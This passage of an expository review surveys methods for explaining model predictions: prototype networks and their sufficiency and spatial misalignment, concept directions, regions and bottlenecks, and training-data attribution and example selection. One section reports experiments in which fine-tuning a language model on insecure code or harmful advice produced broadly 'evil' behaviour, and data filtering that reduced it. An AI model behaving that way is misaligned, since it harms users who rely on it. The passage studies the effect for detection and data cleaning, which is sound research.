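| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
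| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

On every dataset except MNIST, the average was well above ten. An explanation made of 239 patches would be of little use to a birdwatcher. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading for these networks, and that the networks are less interpretable than their designers claimed.

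Wherever there were wrong predictions to measure, they needed longer lists than correct ones. This is probably because the predicted class tends to have a smaller lead over the next class when the network is wrong, so tighter limits on the unlisted scores are needed to guarantee that it stays ahead. Soria and colleagues suggest treating a long list as a warning that the prediction is uncertain.

### Are the lists longer than they need to be?

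The worst case allows each unlisted score to take any value up to the limit, independently of the others, but many of these combinations may be impossible. The CIFAR-10 network represents the whole image with a single vector, and one vector cannot be close to two prototypes that are far from each other. If two prototypes are 10 apart and the image is 2 from the first, its distance from the second must be between 8 and 12. The top-scores method does not account for this constraint, so it allows a near-perfect match to both.

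Soria and colleagues tested a second method that does use these distances. Each of its facts is the distance between one patch and one prototype, and it limits all the other distances by the triangle inequality (no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined). On CIFAR-10, it needed an average of only 8.7 patch-prototype pairs. Each image there has one patch, so this compares directly with the first method's 41.4 prototypes. Nearly four-fifths of those prototypes were listed only because the first method's limits were loose.

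The bird network gains less because it has 49 patches per image, so different patches can match different prototypes, and far more combinations are possible. For correct predictions, the triangle method needed 670.9 pairs. The first method's 217 prototypes are equivalent to about 10,600 pairs, because a prototype's highest score also limits its similarity to the other patches. For wrong predictions, the triangle method needed all 98,000 pairs.

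The triangle method's limits may still be too loose, because they allow any set of vectors at the permitted distances, whether or not a photograph could produce it. The second penguin is also only a list of five scores, and nobody has shown a photograph that produces them. The lengths in the table are therefore upper limits, and some shorter lists may be sufficient for every real image. Explanations that have only failed this test lack a guarantee, which is a serious problem where safety is at stake, but "misleading" is too strong a word for them.

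The triangle method requires a true measure of distance, which many later networks do not use. *Beyond L2* (2026) extends the method to other similarity scores.

One could also design the network so that short explanations are sufficient. In *COMiX*, Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025) present a classifier that finds the training image nearest to the query and takes its label as a provisional class. It then selects a few features typical of that class, finds the training images closest to the query on each feature separately, and predicts the most common label among them. They prove that two queries with the same explanation get the same output, assuming that all the retrieved labels match the provisional one. However, this assumption excludes the close decisions where an explanation would be most useful. The explanation also includes a map of the query's own pixels, so two different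 photographs will rarely share an explanation, and the guarantee may cover little more than the query itself.

### Is the highlighted patch the part the network used?

Even a sufficient list of prototypes can mislead if the pictures do not show what the vectors represent. To highlight a match, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the 5% of pixels with the highest values. This assumes that the vector in the top right of the grid depends on the pixels in the top right of the photograph.

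In a deep network, a vector may depend on much more than the image patch shown for it. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so the area that can affect a vector, its receptive field, grows from layer to layer. *ProtoMask* (2025) notes that this area often covers the entire image. A box around the sparrow's head may mark the location of a vector that also carries information about the grass.

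Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that a network can match a prototype to part of an image that looks very different to a person. They changed small areas of bird photographs by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head had matched the head in the photograph, but after the change it matched the stomach with an even higher score. The network still predicted the correct species, even though its explanation no longer made sense.

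Someone has to design such changes deliberately, but Hoffmann and colleagues also found a problem that could arise by accident. They compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, then trained ProtoPNet on all 200. A compressed test photograph from one of the 100 species matched its prototype strongly, but the uncompressed version, which looked the same to a person, scored much lower. The network had learned to use the traces of compression, and a person could not tell this from a box around the bird's head. Something similar could happen in a hospital if most of the scans showing a disease came from one machine.

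Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether a prototype's score depends only on the pixels inside its box. They drew a box around the top 10% of pixels for the best-matching prototype, then searched for changes outside the box that would lower the prototype's score. In one example, the score fell by 75%. They call this dependence on pixels outside the box spatial misalignment, and measured it in four prototype networks by how far the box moved, how much the score fell and how many prototypes of other classes overtook the original one. ProtoPNet did worst on every measure except the movement of the box, and TesNet did best overall.

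Sacha and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes, so their results show that pixels outside the box can alter a match, but not how much those pixels contributed to the match in the original photograph.

The problem may be worse in vision transformers, a newer type of network in which every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer onwards. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) gives two examples in which a ProtoPNet built on a vision transformer highlighted mostly background. This does not prove that the network ignored the object, because a vector at a background position can contain information about the object. The highlighted area may be where the network stored that information.

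### Making the highlighted region count

One response is to improve the pictures without changing the network. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) replaces the enlarged grid with a method that traces a prototype's score back through the layers to the pixels. This method does not assume that each vector represents only its own part of the photograph, but the network depends on distant pixels as much as before.

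Other methods change the training. Hoffmann and colleagues made ProtoPNet more robust by training it on altered images, but this lowered its accuracy somewhat. Sacha and colleagues pass each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalise any difference between the two grids of similarities. They also cover random rectangles in half of the training images. Together these steps reduced misalignment in all four networks, but the second pass lengthened training by about 40%. The steps reduce the influence of pixels outside the region but don't guarantee that they have no effect.

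A guarantee requires a network in which the outside pixels cannot affect the vector. *ProtoMask* works towards this by dividing the photograph into segments and giving the network a separate view of each. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a vision transformer that divides an object into parts and compares each part, and each pair of parts, with prototypes for every class. Each comparison depends only on the patches credited to it, and a class's logit is exactly the sum of its comparisons. A perfect match adds zero and any mismatch lowers the logit, so the network chooses the class with the smallest total mismatch.

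This network's explanation also takes rival classes into account. For each comparison, it gives the contribution to the predicted class minus the average contribution to the next three classes. These differences add up exactly to the predicted class's lead over the average of the three. However, the average can hide a close rival. If the leads over the three classes are 1, 10 and 10, the average lead is 7, even though the nearest rival is only 1 behind. Listing the contributions against each rival separately would show this but make the explanation longer.

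## How can one prediction be attributed to several concepts?

An explanation by concepts lists each property separately, such as "striped crown" or "wing bars", while a prototype leaves the viewer to guess which property the network matched. A method for producing concept explanations must find each concept inside the model and then measure its contribution to the prediction. Some methods are good at finding concepts but not at measuring their contributions.

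### Directions and regions

The simplest approach treats a concept as a direction in representation space. To find the direction for "stripes", someone trains a linear classifier to separate the representations of images with stripes, such as zebras, from those of images without, such as cows. For a representation h, the classifier computes w · h + b and predicts "stripes" if the result is positive. The vector w, called the concept activation vector, points in the direction that increases the classifier's score for "stripes".

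A prediction's sensitivity to a concept is the dot product of the concept's direction, w, with the gradient of the class's probability with respect to the representation. If the sensitivity to "stripes" is positive, moving the query's representation slightly towards "stripes" would raise the probability. Repeating the calculation for several concepts gives each one a score, but the scores don't add up to the prediction. They also describe only the effects of small moves. If a network already gives "zebra" a probability of 0.999, the probability can barely rise, and the sensitivity to stripes may be close to zero even if the network relied on them.

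Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Concept Activation Regions* that a suitable direction may not exist. Suppose a network places tigers at (0, 0), zebras at (1, 1), lions at (1, 0) and cows at (0, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three, so the network can classify them all correctly. But no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones.

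"Concept Activation Regions" defines a concept as a region in a model's representation space. The region may have curved edges or consist of several separate parts. A support vector classifier finds it by comparing how close a representation lies to examples with and without the concept. On digits, heartbeats and the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs, these regions recognised concepts in new inputs more accurately than directions did, especially in later layers.

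Crabbé and van der Schaar also scored how strongly each class is linked to each concept. With regions, the score is the share of the class's examples whose representations fall inside the concept's region. With directions, it is the share with a positive sensitivity. They compared both scores with the share of examples that people had labelled as showing the concept. For birds, the correlation was 0.86 with regions and 0.52 with directions. The score using directions wrongly linked American crows to yellow wings.

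This comparison favours regions, because the region score and the human labels both measure whether a concept is present. Sensitivity instead measures whether more of the concept would raise the class's probability. A network could represent the wing bars in every sparrow photograph without using them to identify the species. Madsen and colleagues make this point about classifiers trained on a finished model's representations, and cite work in which such classifiers recovered information even from randomised representations.

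Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, then used its representations to recognise the five grades doctors give the cancer, with 90% to 100% accuracy. The grade was not an input, but it can be calculated from two scores that were. The network had kept the information that determines the grade, but this does not show that it used the grades to predict deaths.

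### Making the prediction pass through concepts

A concept bottleneck avoids this problem by design. The first part of the network estimates how strongly each named concept is present, and the second part calculates the logits from those estimates alone. Madsen and colleagues credit the design to Koh and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020. If the second part is linear, then apart from a possible constant,

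logit of a class = sum over concepts of (activation × weight for that class)

The table shows an invented example for the birdwatcher's sparrow.

| Concept | Activation | Added to clay-coloured sparrow | Added to Brewer's sparrow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaked back | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Striped crown | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Buff cheek | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pale eye ring | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
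| Total | | 5.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

The streaked back contributes most to the winning logit but has no effect on the choice between the two species, because it adds the same amount to both logits. The eye ring contributes nothing to the winning logit, yet it is the main reason the decision was close. An explanation that ranked concepts by their contribution to the predicted class would put the streaked back first and leave out the eye ring. The last column better explains why the network chose one species over the other.

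Training a bottleneck requires labels for the concepts as well as the classes, so someone has to choose the concepts beforehand. Crabbé and van der Schaar consider this unsuitable for tasks where nobody yet knows which properties matter. The labels can also be incomplete, as with the "sports" variable that carried hidden information about gender.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs put a bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. No suitable list of concepts existed, so they made one. They had a language model tag 44 million short passages with about 500 million words and phrases, then merged these tags into over 33,000 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus with these concepts.

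Annotators saw the characteristic words of 100 concepts, without the labels, to test whether the concepts meant something to people. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. For 34 concepts, raters then scored how well various names fitted the words. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written.

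Steerling-8B splits its final representation into three parts:

- **Known concepts.** Each named concept has its own vector, which the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. The known part is the sum of these products.
- **Unknown concepts.** The model calculates this part in the same way, from about three times as many concepts that it learned without labels.
- **Residual.** This is whatever the other two parts fail to reproduce.

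Each token's logit is the dot product of this representation with the token's weights, so it splits into the same three parts. A concept's contribution is its activation times the dot product of its vector with the token's weights. The final version of the model uses 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each position, so at most 160 concepts contribute to a logit.

As with the prototype language model PRISM, the sum is exact because of how the residual is defined, so the size of the residual is more informative than the exactness of the sum. Madsen and colleagues took the absolute values of the three parts' contributions to each logit and calculated the share that came from concepts, which averaged 87.6%. Removing the residual would have raised this share to 100%, but they kept the residual because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

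The 87.6% combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction comes from known concepts alone. If the known concepts contributed 1, the unknown concepts 6 and the residual 1, the share would be 87.5%, although known concepts contributed only an eighth of the total. Opposing contributions within each of these three parts also cancel before the share is calculated. If one known concept adds 5.0 and another subtracts 4.8, together they count as only 0.2.

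Changing a concept's activation in the final sum changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount. Making the whole model respond to a concept is harder. Madsen and colleagues tried adding a concept's vector to the representations in earlier layers while the model generated text. After the main stage of training, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. They attribute this to the lack of such additions in training, and included some in the next stage. After that stage, a language model's average rating of how clearly the target concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

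The sum also does not explain why a concept was active. It may show that "state elections" raised the logit for "ballot", but not how the layers before the bottleneck produced that concept's activation.

### Concepts as clusters of training words

A fixed list of concepts omits any property that nobody thought to label. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, instead look for groups that already exist in the model's representations. Their method, LACOAT, explains a prediction in four steps:

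1. It computes a representation for each word of the training text in its context, then clusters similar representations. This separates the verb "trump" from the same word in the name of a tower. Depending on the task, Yu and colleagues used 400 or 600 clusters.
2. For the query, it scores each token's contribution to the prediction with integrated gradients. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together make up half of the total.
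3. A classifier trained on the clusters assigns each of these tokens to one of them.
4. The explanation shows members of those clusters, along with a summary by ChatGPT of what they have in common with the query.

Running these steps at different layers gives different concepts. For one negative film review, the most important word in the first layer belonged to a cluster of comparatives and superlatives, both favourable and unfavourable. In the middle layer, the cluster contained negative adjectives and adverbs.

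In the last layer, the most important token was a special one that represents the whole text. Its cluster therefore consists of whole training sentences, and the explanation shows five of them, chosen at random. The "concept" here is again a set of training examples, and the reader has to work out what they share.

The sentences can still reveal a mistake. When a model labelled a negative review as positive, the cluster contained both praise and criticism, which gave the reader a reason to doubt the label. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" in the review corrected the label, and the sentences in the new cluster were all critical.

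ChatGPT's summaries need more caution. Yu and colleagues found that when they told ChatGPT the predicted label, it explained how the label fitted the sentences whether or not the label was correct, so they withheld the label. A convincing summary may show only that ChatGPT can find a connection, not that the model used it.

The classifier in the third step also makes mistakes. In tests on the last layer of BERT, it chose the right cluster for 68% of representations from a sentiment task, so a reader would often see sentences from the wrong cluster. Many of the errors were probably confusions between neighbouring clusters, because the right cluster was among the classifier's top five choices 94% of the time.

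### What happens when the top concept is removed

To test whether the model depended on the top concept, Yu and colleagues averaged the representations in that concept's cluster and subtracted that average from the query's final representation. For comparison, they subtracted random vectors of the same length. The table gives results for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removing the concept | Predictions changed | Changed by a random vector |
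|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The cluster averages contain information the classifier depends on, at least for the first two tasks, but that information may be little more than the class itself. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95% of the sentiment clusters came almost entirely from positive reviews or almost entirely from negative ones. Subtracting the average of a positive cluster would then remove "positive" along with anything more specific, such as praise for the acting.

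A random vector is a weak comparison because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to any direction the classifier uses. A better test would subtract the average of a different cluster with the same label. If that changed just as many predictions, the choice of cluster would add little to the explanation.

The subtraction may also produce a representation unlike any the classifier was trained on. A text's representation resembles the average of its own cluster, so subtracting that average removes most of the representation. If the classifier then assigned the same label to almost every review, its accuracy on the sentiment task would be near 50%, assuming similar numbers of positive and negative reviews.

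On the third task, removing the top concept changed few predictions. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information was spread over several concepts, since the task requires comparing two sentences. Testing this would require removing those concepts together, because removing only one might have little effect.

### Comparing an image's concepts with what is usual

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduced prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) for images. PCX treats each neuron in a layer as a concept and illustrates it with the training images for which that neuron mattered most. To explain a prediction, PCX traces the class's logit back through the network and gives each neuron a relevance score, which estimates its contribution to the logit.

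A relevance score is hard to interpret without knowing which scores are normal. PCX therefore calculates the scores for every training image of a class and groups images with similar patterns of scores by fitting a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the data as several clusters, each with its own centre and spread. Dreyer and colleagues call the centres prototypes. Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, these are average patterns of relevance, and the network doesn't use them to make predictions. PCX illustrates each prototype with the training image whose scores are closest to it.

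The explanation subtracts the nearest prototype's relevance scores from the query's. In an invented example, a flamingo photograph scores 0.30 for "feathers", 0.25 for "water" and 0.10 for "red", while the prototype scores 0.30, 0.10 and 0.25 for the same concepts. The feathers are as relevant as usual, but the network relied more on the water and less on the colour. Dreyer and colleagues show a real flamingo photograph with the same pattern. A list of the top concepts would have included water but would not have shown that red contributed unusually little.

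However, what is typical for a network may be wrong. The most characteristic concept for ImageNet's "carton" class was a Chinese watermark on many of the training photographs, so a network that recognised a carton by its watermark would look normal. Another network confidently labelled an unrelated blurred image as a "Windsor tie", and PCX also classed this as normal because many training photographs of ties were blurred.

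The boundary between normal and unusual also depends on the number of prototypes, which the user chooses. Photographs of cats sitting in cartons first appeared as outliers, because the network was using the cats to predict "carton". With more protoypes, these photographs had their own prototype and counted as normal.

PCX is better supported as a way of finding unusual predictions than as an account of their causes. Dreyer and colleagues removed the most relevant concepts of each class's prototype and measured how far the logit fell. Relevance scores did only slightly better than the neurons' highest activations, with 12.2 against 11.9 for one network and 7.4 against 6.3 for another. The gap was much larger in spotting images from other classes of the same animal family. On a scale where chance is 50, relevance scored 71 to 83 and activations 54 to 58, depending on the network.

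### Which training examples strengthened a concept?

A model learns its concepts from training data, so one can also ask which examples strengthened a concept. Ordinary influence functions estimate an example's effect on the loss for a particular answer, which depends on every word of that answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favours examples that share superficial features with the query. Its method instead estimates an example's effect on a concept.

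Let v be a concept's direction at some layer. The concept's activation for the query is the dot product of v with the query's representation at that layer. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the query's loss in the influence formula with g_v, the gradient of this activation with respect to the parameters. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so

change in the concept's activation when example z is removed ≈ (1/n) g_v · H⁻¹g′

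As before, g′ is the gradient of the loss on z, H is the Hessian and n is the number of training examples. If the result is negative, removing z would lower the activation, so z strengthened the concept.

In one case, a model answered a question about revenge by recommending violence and mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by subject. Ordinary influence functions favoured groups about legal terms and tax relief. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", favoured groups about crime, oppression and conspiracy theories.

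The first result may be correct, since examples about legal terms may well have affected the answer's legal wording. Concept Influence explains why the concept "evil" was active, but whether the concept affected the answer must still be shown separately.

### Filtering data and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the method by retraining. They used four datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on bad behaviour in one narrow area also behaves badly in others. The datasets contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems, each mixed with an equal number of harmless examples.

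They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on each dataset. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on "evil" in the model's five most evil answers. They removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the model and had another language model rate how evil its answers were.

Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, training on the whole dataset gave a score near 1 out of 100, while training on the selected examples gave a score about ten times as high.

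Because the models were retrained, this is direct evidence that the selected examples as a group affected the behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how any single example affected it, or of why a model gave one particular answer.

### A faster method that loses the query

The full calculation took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, not counting the work of inverting the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper versions by leaving parts out:

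- Ignoring the curvature, and how the parameters connect the two inputs' representations, leaves the dot product of v with the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to its representation.
- Projection Difference replaces that gradient with the representation of the training answer minus the representation of the answer the model would have given. It took 142 seconds.
- Vector Filter also drops the model's own answer and calculates only v · a, where a is the training example's representation. It took 57 seconds, which makes it about 20 times faster than Concept Influence.

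Vector Filter's formula no longer contains the query, so it ranks the training examples in the same order for every prediction. It also ignores whether the model still had anything to learn from an example. Although the formula was derived from an estimate of cause, it only measures how strongly each example expresses the concept.

This matters most when harmful examples don't resemble the harm they cause. Vector Filter worked well for extreme opinions and medical advice but sometimes failed completely on mathematics mistakes. Wrong sums probably barely activate the concept "evil", even if training on many of them makes a model behave badly elsewhere.

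On ordinary data, however, Vector Filter did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned the older Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, a few per cent of which were toxic. Training on all of them raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When trained on only the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter ranked safest, the model again scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. So resemblance can be a good basis for cleaning data, even though it cannot explain a particular answer.

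### Through which concepts did an example act?

One can also start from an influential training example and ask which of its concepts account for its influence. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that take both images and text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, with each direction serving as a concept.

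MOSAIC takes each concept active in the training example and multiplies its activation by the rate at which the example's influence changes with that activation. It can do this separately for each word and image patch. For an influential chest X-ray, the result could show which concept mattered, where it appeared in the image and which phrase of the report went with it.

Yao and colleagues checked the rankings by removing concepts from the model. When a version of Google's Gemma model answered questions about images, removing the 256 concepts ranked highest by influence changed 38.3% of the answers, while removing the 256 most active concepts changed 8.3%. This suggests that the most active concepts are often not the ones that matter most to the answer. But removing 256 concepts at once measures their combined effect, so a short list from the top of the ranking could still include concepts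 with little effect.

### Two lists for the same output

Steerling-8B can show training texts alongside the concepts for an output. The concepts' scores come from the sum that produced the logits, but the texts are found by a search that plays no part in calculating the logits.

Before training Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues used a different model to compute vectors for about 11 billion passages of the training data. To find passages for an output, they average Steerling-8B's representations over the output's tokens. A small network converts the average into the other model's representation space, and the search returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that these passages caused the output, because influence functions would take too much computation at this scale.

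Madsen and colleagues argue that retrieval is meaningful if the similarities reflect the model's own representations, and that using the model's own encoder guarantees this. Steerling-8B's search lacks that guarantee because another model computed the passages' vectors, so even the claim of resemblance needs qualifying. In a test with 1,000 passages from the index, the search returned the passage itself among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the compressed index works, but the test did not cover the conversion from Steerling-8B's representations.

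Suppose the model writes "ballot" and the screen shows these two lists (the numbers are invented).

| Concept | Contribution to the logit | Training text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| State elections | 2.0 | Article on a recount | 0.91 |
| Ballot counting | 1.5 | Guide to postal voting | 0.88 |
| Formal tone | 0.3 | Report on a local election | 0.87 |

Setting the activation of "state elections" to zero in the final sum lowers the logit for "ballot" by exactly 2.0. We can't predict a comparable effect from the similarity of 0.91. Deleting the article on the recount and retraining might change nothing, as with the sparrow photographs from a single burst.

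Agreement between the lists is not independent evidence either. Madsen and colleagues expect the search to find texts that share concepts with the output, because training organised the model's representations around those concepts. Articles about elections would tend to appear beside "state elections" even if the model had learned nothing from them.

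## Which few training examples should be shown?

An influence method scores every training example, but an explanation has room for only a few. The highest-scoring examples can make a poor explanation even when every score is right, because the same unusual examples rank first for many different queries and several of the top examples may be near-copies of one another.

### The same outliers for every query

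A training example that the model fits badly, such as a mislabelled photograph, usually shifts the parameters a lot, so it can have a high influence score for almost any query.

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how often this happens. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and found the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. These 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different images. The network gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of just 0.51.

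Their correction asks which example could change the query's loss the most if every example could change the model by only the same small amount. The answer is to divide each influence score by the length of the parameter shift, ‖H⁻¹g′‖:

relative influence = (g · H⁻¹g′) / ‖H⁻¹g′‖

For any one query, relative influence ranks examples by a cosine instead of a dot product. Its top-five lists contained 26,381 different images, with an average probability of 0.91. In another test, a network classified the surname "Vasyukov" as Russian. The six most influential training names, including "Tokovoi" and "Bakai", were all Russian names that the network mistook for Japanese. The six names with the highest relative influence all ended in "kov".

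Barshan and colleagues also tested both measures on 100 handwritten digits, removing the top-ranked training example for each digit and retraining a logistic regression model. Removing the example with the highest influence raised the loss on the digit by 0.0106 on average, and removing the one with the highest relative influence raised it by 0.0084, a difference within the margin of error. But the model's parameters moved only about a tenth as far with relative influence. For this simple model, relative influence found examples that affected the query about as much but had much less effect on everything else.

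Relative influence divides an example's influence on the prediction by its overall effect, so it may leave out a mislabelled photograph even when removing that photograph would change the prediction most. In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) object that badly fitted examples can be very informative when the query is ambiguous. Barshan and colleagues accept that someone repairing a model may want to see examples ranked by influence as well as by relative influence.

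### Two copies of one photograph

Near-copies cause a different problem, because leave-one-out retraining can miss their combined influence. For example, a classifier might give the birdwatcher's sparrow the label of the closest training photograph. The two closest are identical copies of a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, and all the others show Brewer's sparrows. Deleting one copy leaves the label unchanged because the other copy is just as close, but deleting both changes the label to Brewer's sparrow. Leave-one-out retraining therefore gives each copy a score of zero, although together they determine the prediction.

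The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the credit differently. Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data in *Data Shapley* (2019). Suppose the training examples are added one at a time. An example's Shapley value is how much the result changes when that example is added, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose the result is 1 if the classifier answers "clay-coloured sparrow" and 0 otherwise. Whichever copy comes first changes the result from 0 to 1, and the second copy changes nothing. Each copy comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 1/2.

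Each of twelve copies would have a value of 1/12. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects to this equal split when the values determine payment, because someone who merely duplicated a dataset would receive half of its value. In an explanation, the split can cause all twelve copies to rank below a less important photograph that has no copies.

Whether to show the second copy depends on whether the first is already on the list, so it can't be decided from a fixed score. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, use a simple model to calculate how many groups of examples a ranking by fixed scores misses. The training set consists of equally important groups of interchangeable examples, and one example from each group is enough. Any score that treats interchangeable examples alike gives every example the same value, so the top of the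 ranking is a random draw. With ten large groups, ten examples drawn this way cover 6.5 groups on average, whereas picking from a new group each time covers all ten. Bai and Zhi were studying how to choose training data, but the same calculation applies to choosing examples to show a reader.

### Do the effects of several examples add up?

Influence functions estimate the effect of a group of training examples by adding up the examples' individual scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this with logistic regression on five datasets in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group. In most groups, the examples had something in common, such as similar features or the same class. The sums ranked the groups almost correctly, with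 rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually understated the size of the effects.

Some of this agreement is probably due to group size. The groups varied a hundredfold in size, and larger groups tend to have both larger sums and larger effects. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data on which the sum had the wrong sign, and they left open whether their results hold for neural networks.

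Sums can go badly wrong with copies. The earlier three-point example fitted y = θx to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0). Adding a second copy of (3, 0) gives these results:

| Points removed | Prediction at x = 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | – |
| One copy of (3, 0) | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Both copies of (3, 0) | 2.00 | 1.57 |

Removing both copies of a training point can have 5.6 times the effect of removing one. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove that in least squares, removing all c copies of a point has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one, where h is the leverage of each copy. This ratio is always greater than c and grows without limit as the copies' combined leverage approaches 1. They call this amplification. The opposite effect, cancellation, can occur when removing the two points with the largest individual effects changes a prediction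 less than removing only the first, because once the first is gone, removing the second may move the prediction in the opposite direction.

One way to find the set of examples whose removal changes a prediction most is to remove the most influential example, refit the model, recalculate all the scores and repeat. Hu and colleagues found that this adaptive method beat taking the top examples from a single ranking, on average, for every set size they tried. They tested it on a regression task, a table of measurements and a small network for MNIST. Recalculating helps with cancellation but may not help with copies. In the sparrow example, removing any one example has zero effect, so neither copy ranks above the other examples at the first step.

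Adding up scores is therefore least reliable for tight clusters of similar examples, which often fill the top of a ranking. Tests that remove random groups, such as the one for MAGIC, can miss this because a random group rarely includes a whole cluster.

### Rules that vary the list

Several methods choose the list as a whole instead of ranking examples separately. Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, look for the list with the highest value of

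total influence + γ × diversity

In the main version of the method, diversity is higher when the listed examples are less similar to one another, and the user sets γ to control how much diversity counts. The method builds the list one example at a time. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, accepting 10% less influence increased diversity by 50%. However, an example that is unlike everything else also adds diversity, so the list can still include outliers. Bhatt and colleagues accept this because they aim to avoid repetition, not to exclude unusual examples.

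AIDE adds a term for similarity to the query, which helps keep out irrelevant outliers:

sum of (α × size of influence + β × similarity to the query) + γ × diversity

AIDE first sorts the training examples by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the predicted label. An example with a different label can still support the prediction, like the heron that weakened the link between grass and Brewer's sparrows. Nematov and colleagues call this "support by contrast". If the prediction seems correct, AIDE shows supporting examples with both kinds of label. If the prediction is ambiguous, AIDE shows supporting examples with the predicted label and opposing examples with a different label. If the prediction is wrong, AIDE shows examples from all four groups.

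Facility location is named after the problem of placing depots so that every customer has one nearby. It maximises coverage, which is the sum of every candidate's similarity to the closest example on the list. Suppose there are five candidate photographs: three from one burst, one of a sparrow on a fence and one of a sparrow on snow. The burst photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, all other pairs have a similarity of 0.2, and each photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself. A list of the three burst photographs has a coverage of 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 3.4. A list of one burst photograph, the fence and the snow has a coverage of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 + 1 = 4.8. An outlier adds little to the coverage of other candidates, so when there are many candidates this rule favours typical examples more than DIVINE's main version does.

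### Removing a set or learning only from it

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set of examples by how much it reduces uncertainty about the query's output. A trained network gives one fixed output, so they replace it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives a variance for each prediction. They define two scores:

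- **Information loss** is the rise in uncertainty when the set is missing from the training data.
- **Information gain** is the fall in uncertainty when the set is the only training data.

The two scores treat duplicate examples in opposite ways. Suppose the training set is only two copies of one photograph, and the variance of the query's output is 1 with no data, 1/2 with one copy and 1/3 with both. For a Gaussian, the change in uncertainty, in nats, is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the variances.

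| Set | Information loss | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Both copies | 0.55 | 0.55 |

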